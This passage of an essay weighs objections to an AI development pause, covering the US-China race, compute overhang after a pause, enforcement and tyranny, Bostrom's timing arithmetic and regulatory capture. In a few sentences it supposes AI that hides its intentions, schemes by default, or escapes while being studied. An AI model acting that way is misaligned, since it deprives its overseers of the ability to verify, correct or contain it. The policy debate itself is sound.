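Shulman thinks fear of disaster and eagerness to get AI first grow together, which is a less simple picture than the valley. He added in a comment on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that explosive industrial growth driven by AI could let one country safely disarm its rivals, ending the nuclear stalemate. Leaders would then have to trust a deal with those rivals or expand as fast as they could, and if the talks failed, every option would look frightening.

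Shulman and Barten also disagreed about what people still need to learn. Shulman thought the biggest obstacle to something like a ban was doubt about whether AI would be misaligned. In Barten's experience, people readily believe AI would be misaligned but can't believe it will soon be strong enough to take over. If Barten is right about the public, telling people how powerful AI may become addresses the doubt they still have. Officials may be different, because companies and generals already tell them about AI's power. For them, evidence that developers are losing control of their systems would probably do more good than another impressive demonstration.

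### Did fear feed the race between the United States and China?

The US and Chinese governments were competing over AI well before the warnings of September 2026. A White House memo had already accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), published a week before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, reported that both governments saw AI as critical to their economic and military strength and disagreed about chips, copying and regulation.

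At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed on the hotline for AI incidents and on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the meeting, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

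In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi gives up little by taking this position, since China is behind and has good reason to want the leading country to slow down.

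This looks more like Shulman's picture than a simple valley. The governments began to talk about the danger while they kept competing. Trump did put the director of national intelligence in charge of his AI task force, as one would expect if officials were starting to treat AI mainly as a security matter. But three months of evidence is too little to show that alarm made either country race harder than it would have anyway.

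The pressure to race also depends on how close the rival is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. Comparing two data centres can't measure the gap between two countries, but the estimate suggests that the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead in hardware.

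The gap between the countries' models seems much smaller. Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways to distill American models, AsiaOne reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This could undercut American limits on chip sales, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

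Whether an American pause would also slow China depends on who is right about this. If Chinese progress comes mainly from copying, it would, because Chinese developers would soon run out of stronger models to copy. If copying is only a small part of their progress, they could keep going and overtake American developers, though with less compute. American developers also depend on Chinese models to some extent. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models that anyone can download.

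### Would a partial pause help careless developers?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably cover only some Western countries. She thought a worldwide agreement was very unlikely because each government could gain so much wealth and military power by staying out, or by joining and cheating. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to work for companies in other countries, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead while they could, and the countries that had paused might eventually threaten them with war.

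Tax havens are a fair comparison. Most governments would like to get rid of them, but they survive because countries that offer low taxes attract so much money. But AI chips are harder to move than money. A group of countries that included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could deny outsiders new chips, which no group of countries can do with capital. Belrose's objection is therefore strong against a pause in one country, but considerably weaker against a pause that also includes chip controls.

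The length of a pause also matters. OpenAI remained among the leaders after its short pause in 2026, but nobody has tested whether a company or country could stop for two years without falling behind.

Belrose also expected a pause to damage safety research. Researchers improve AI by watching how it behaves, correcting it and trying again, and a pause would limit them to doing this with older models. Belrose thought alignment researchers had achieved little before 2020, when they had no general-purpose AI to study, and feared that a pause would push them back to untested theory.

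That objection was stronger in 2023, when the proposed pause would have stopped development at GPT-4. Researchers who paused now would have much more capable models to examine, which is why Amodei thinks slowing down makes more sense today. Belrose was also unusually optimistic about alignment, partly because researchers can read and adjust every connection inside an AI, which they can't do with a brain. Anyone who shares that optimism will see little benefit in a pause to weigh against its drawbacks, while Byrnes would see much more because he expects the next kind of AI to scheme by default.

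### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

If governments stopped large training runs but let companies keep improving chips and methods, developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once when the pause ended. AI might then jump past the level at which people could still correct its mistakes. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty.

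Better training methods would add to this. Take a five-year pause in which chips improve fourfold and methods improve by a factor of 2.7 a year, the historical rate for language models. At the end, the same budget would buy

4 × 2.7⁵ ≈ 570 times

as much effective computing power as at the start. Forethought's estimate of progress when nobody can use more compute was only 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate the factor would be about 100. It would be higher if companies had also stockpiled chips.

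The danger after a pause is that several years of AI progress would arrive within months. AI would end up no more advanced than it would have been without the pause, since developers would have made the same improvements anyway. Governments could spread out the progress by raising the limit in steps. If they tripled the effective compute allowed for training runs every six months, developers would need about three years to work through a 570-fold backlog.

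Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such a careful exit, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and each step would become a political fight. Supporters of a pause answer that a good one would also cover chips and research, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does, so much less of either would accumulate during it. That reply works, but it requires inspectors in chip factories and universities, which will not reassure people who fear the enforcers more than the AI.

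### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett, who wants governments to track chips) is more worried about a pause that succeeds in delaying AI. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A pause might last that long even if its supporters wanted a short one. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. A strict requirement to prove that an AI is safe could also cause a long delay, because an AI might hide its intentions, which would make its safety hard to prove.

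His view has mixed historical support. Biologists fairly quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms. The American pause on funding some gain-of-function research ended after three years, although stricter rules followed in 2026. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union later resumed testing, and the three countries then banned most tests by treaty in 1963.

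Matthew Barnett argued mainly that a pause becomes harder to enforce every year. Using one estimate of how much computing a human brain does, he suggested that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of computing that cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a worldwide ban made chips eleven times more expensive, the usual fall in prices could cancel that within about a decade. Methods would also improve, often through small experiments and published papers. He thought that stopping all this for more than a few decades would probably require a world government with police-state powers. Such a government could last, and people might lose both their freedom and the benefits of AI.

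Barten had already answered a commenter with a similar fear. He expected people to keep their democracies and freedom of expression. He said some industries and researchers would be unable to do things they wanted to do, but that this is "not at all uncommon". The commenter wasn't satisfied, and asked for an enforcement scheme that could stop dangerous AI indefinitely but that officials couldn't use to silence dissidents.

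As long as dangerous AI needs huge data centres, Barten has a good answer to the worry that enforcing limits would lead to tyranny. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a world police state, and a camera in a server hall reveals very little about anyone's political opinions. This answer weakens as the necessary hardware shrinks and inspectors have to watch people instead, so the risk of tyranny grows the longer a pause lasts.

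Governments might also abandon a pause before resorting to totalitarian rule to enforce it. One reply to Matthew Barnett was that people and states would almost certainly prefer advanced AI to totalitarian rule, so a pause is much more likely to fail than to produce a successful tyranny. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, where rulers don't consult the public.

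AI could also help a tyrant directly. In the discussion under Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the commenter Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, supported a pause partly because he thought advanced AI makes such rule more likely. Another commenter feared a selective pause, in which ordinary developers have to stop while governments and a few favoured companies continue in secret. A treaty that exempts national security could produce such a pause, which would combine the dangers of AI with a monopoly on it.

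### What would people lose by waiting?

A successful superintelligence might cure most diseases and even ageing, so a pause could lead to more deaths as well as financial losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In the simplest version, the average person alive today has 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone, with probability x, or lets people live about 1,400 years, which is the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it at once raises average life expectancy if

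(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Bostrom has since stressed that no one should call a 97% risk acceptable. In the calculation, a small chance of a very long life can make up for a large chance of immediate death. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and counts only people already alive. The forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, acknowledges that a full answer would also have to consider minimising existential risk. Someone who cares about future generations would accept a far longer delay. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects in *full speed ahead* that the paper argues for speeding AI up, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

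It is more useful to ask how much each year of delay must reduce the risk of extinction. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would save all of them. A one-year pause would then be worth it, even for people who ignore future generations, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at Barten's 10%, a one-year pause would have to lower it to about 9.2%, and a ten-year pause to about 2%.

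Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett debated almost the same calculation under Tabarrok's post. Kokotajlo thought a one-year pause around the arrival of AI as capable as humans would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he didn't see how any policy could lower it by ten points, though he found it plausible that a one-year pause could meet the lower threshold.

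Bostrom similarly concludes that, in many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. But this plan assumes that developers will recognise the right moment and can still stop. A takeover-level AI could escape while they were studying it, in which case waiting so long to pause would have been a mistake.

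### Would governments write bad rules?

Governments might also use their power badly. Tabarrok argued in the discussion that companies take better account of the distant future than politicians do. A farmer about to retire still has a reason to preserve the soil, because the sale price of the farm depends on it, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. The comparison fails for extinction because the farmer bears the whole loss of a ruined farm, while shareholders in an AI company can lose only the value of their shares, however many other people the company puts at risk.

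Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, accepted that AI could cause extinction but thought campaigners had paid too little attention to how regulation might make this more likely. He said that rules strict enough to satisfy people who think doom is almost certain could lead to totalitarian government. They could also put officials in charge of aligning AI when companies would have done it better. Kokotajlo replied that regulation does often misfire, but that a world without it is in even more danger. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die untreated.

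They agreed more about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Kokotajlo recalled calling this the most likely outcome. He feared that rules based on testing models and fixing the problems would end up pausing everyone except the big companies that most need to stop, and said disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. Large companies can afford the paperwork, employ most of the experts and meet officials far more often than campaigners do.

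Simple rules are harder to capture. A flat ban on training runs above a certain size leaves a company less to negotiate than a duty to keep risks "acceptable". Kokotajlo also suggested making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe, so that nobody could run a secret project. His most ambitious idea was to move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each large training run. That would make capture by one company difficult, but it would concentrate the power that Matthew Barnett fears.

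### Which objections apply to every limit?

Some of these objections would count even against a well-run pause, while others are reasons to enforce it better.

| Objection | What it applies to | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness feeds a race | Awareness of AI's power without awareness of the danger | After new warnings, governments drop safety checks to move faster | They give each other notice of large training runs |
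| Careless developers take the lead | A pause that leaves out important countries | Foreign companies keep improving at the same rate after American ones stop | They slow down once they have no stronger models to copy |
| Progress jumps afterwards | A pause that ignores chips and methods, or ends suddenly | The first models after a pause are far above the earlier trend | They are close to it |
| Safety research stalls | Any limit on the most capable models | Methods developed on older models fail on newer ones | The methods still work |
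| The enforcers become tyrants | Any limit that has to last after dangerous AI becomes cheap | Officials use AI inspections against critics or search private computers | Courts and legislatures refuse to extend their powers |
| People lose great benefits | Any limit, in proportion to its length | Only general-purpose AI finds important cures | Specialised AI finds them too |
| Companies capture the regulator | Complicated rules with exemptions | The rules stop small developers but not leading ones | A regulator stops a leading company against its wishes |

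Belrose argued that a worldwide pause was unlikely to work and would be harmful if it did. These claims are consistent, but a critic can't count the full harm of both outcomes, because a pause too weak to stop a foreign laboratory will not also become an inescapable world police state. Critics who mainly expect evasion should want governments to track chips before they pause anything, while those who mainly fear tyranny should want inspectors' powers to cover only large data centres and to expire unless legislatures renew them.
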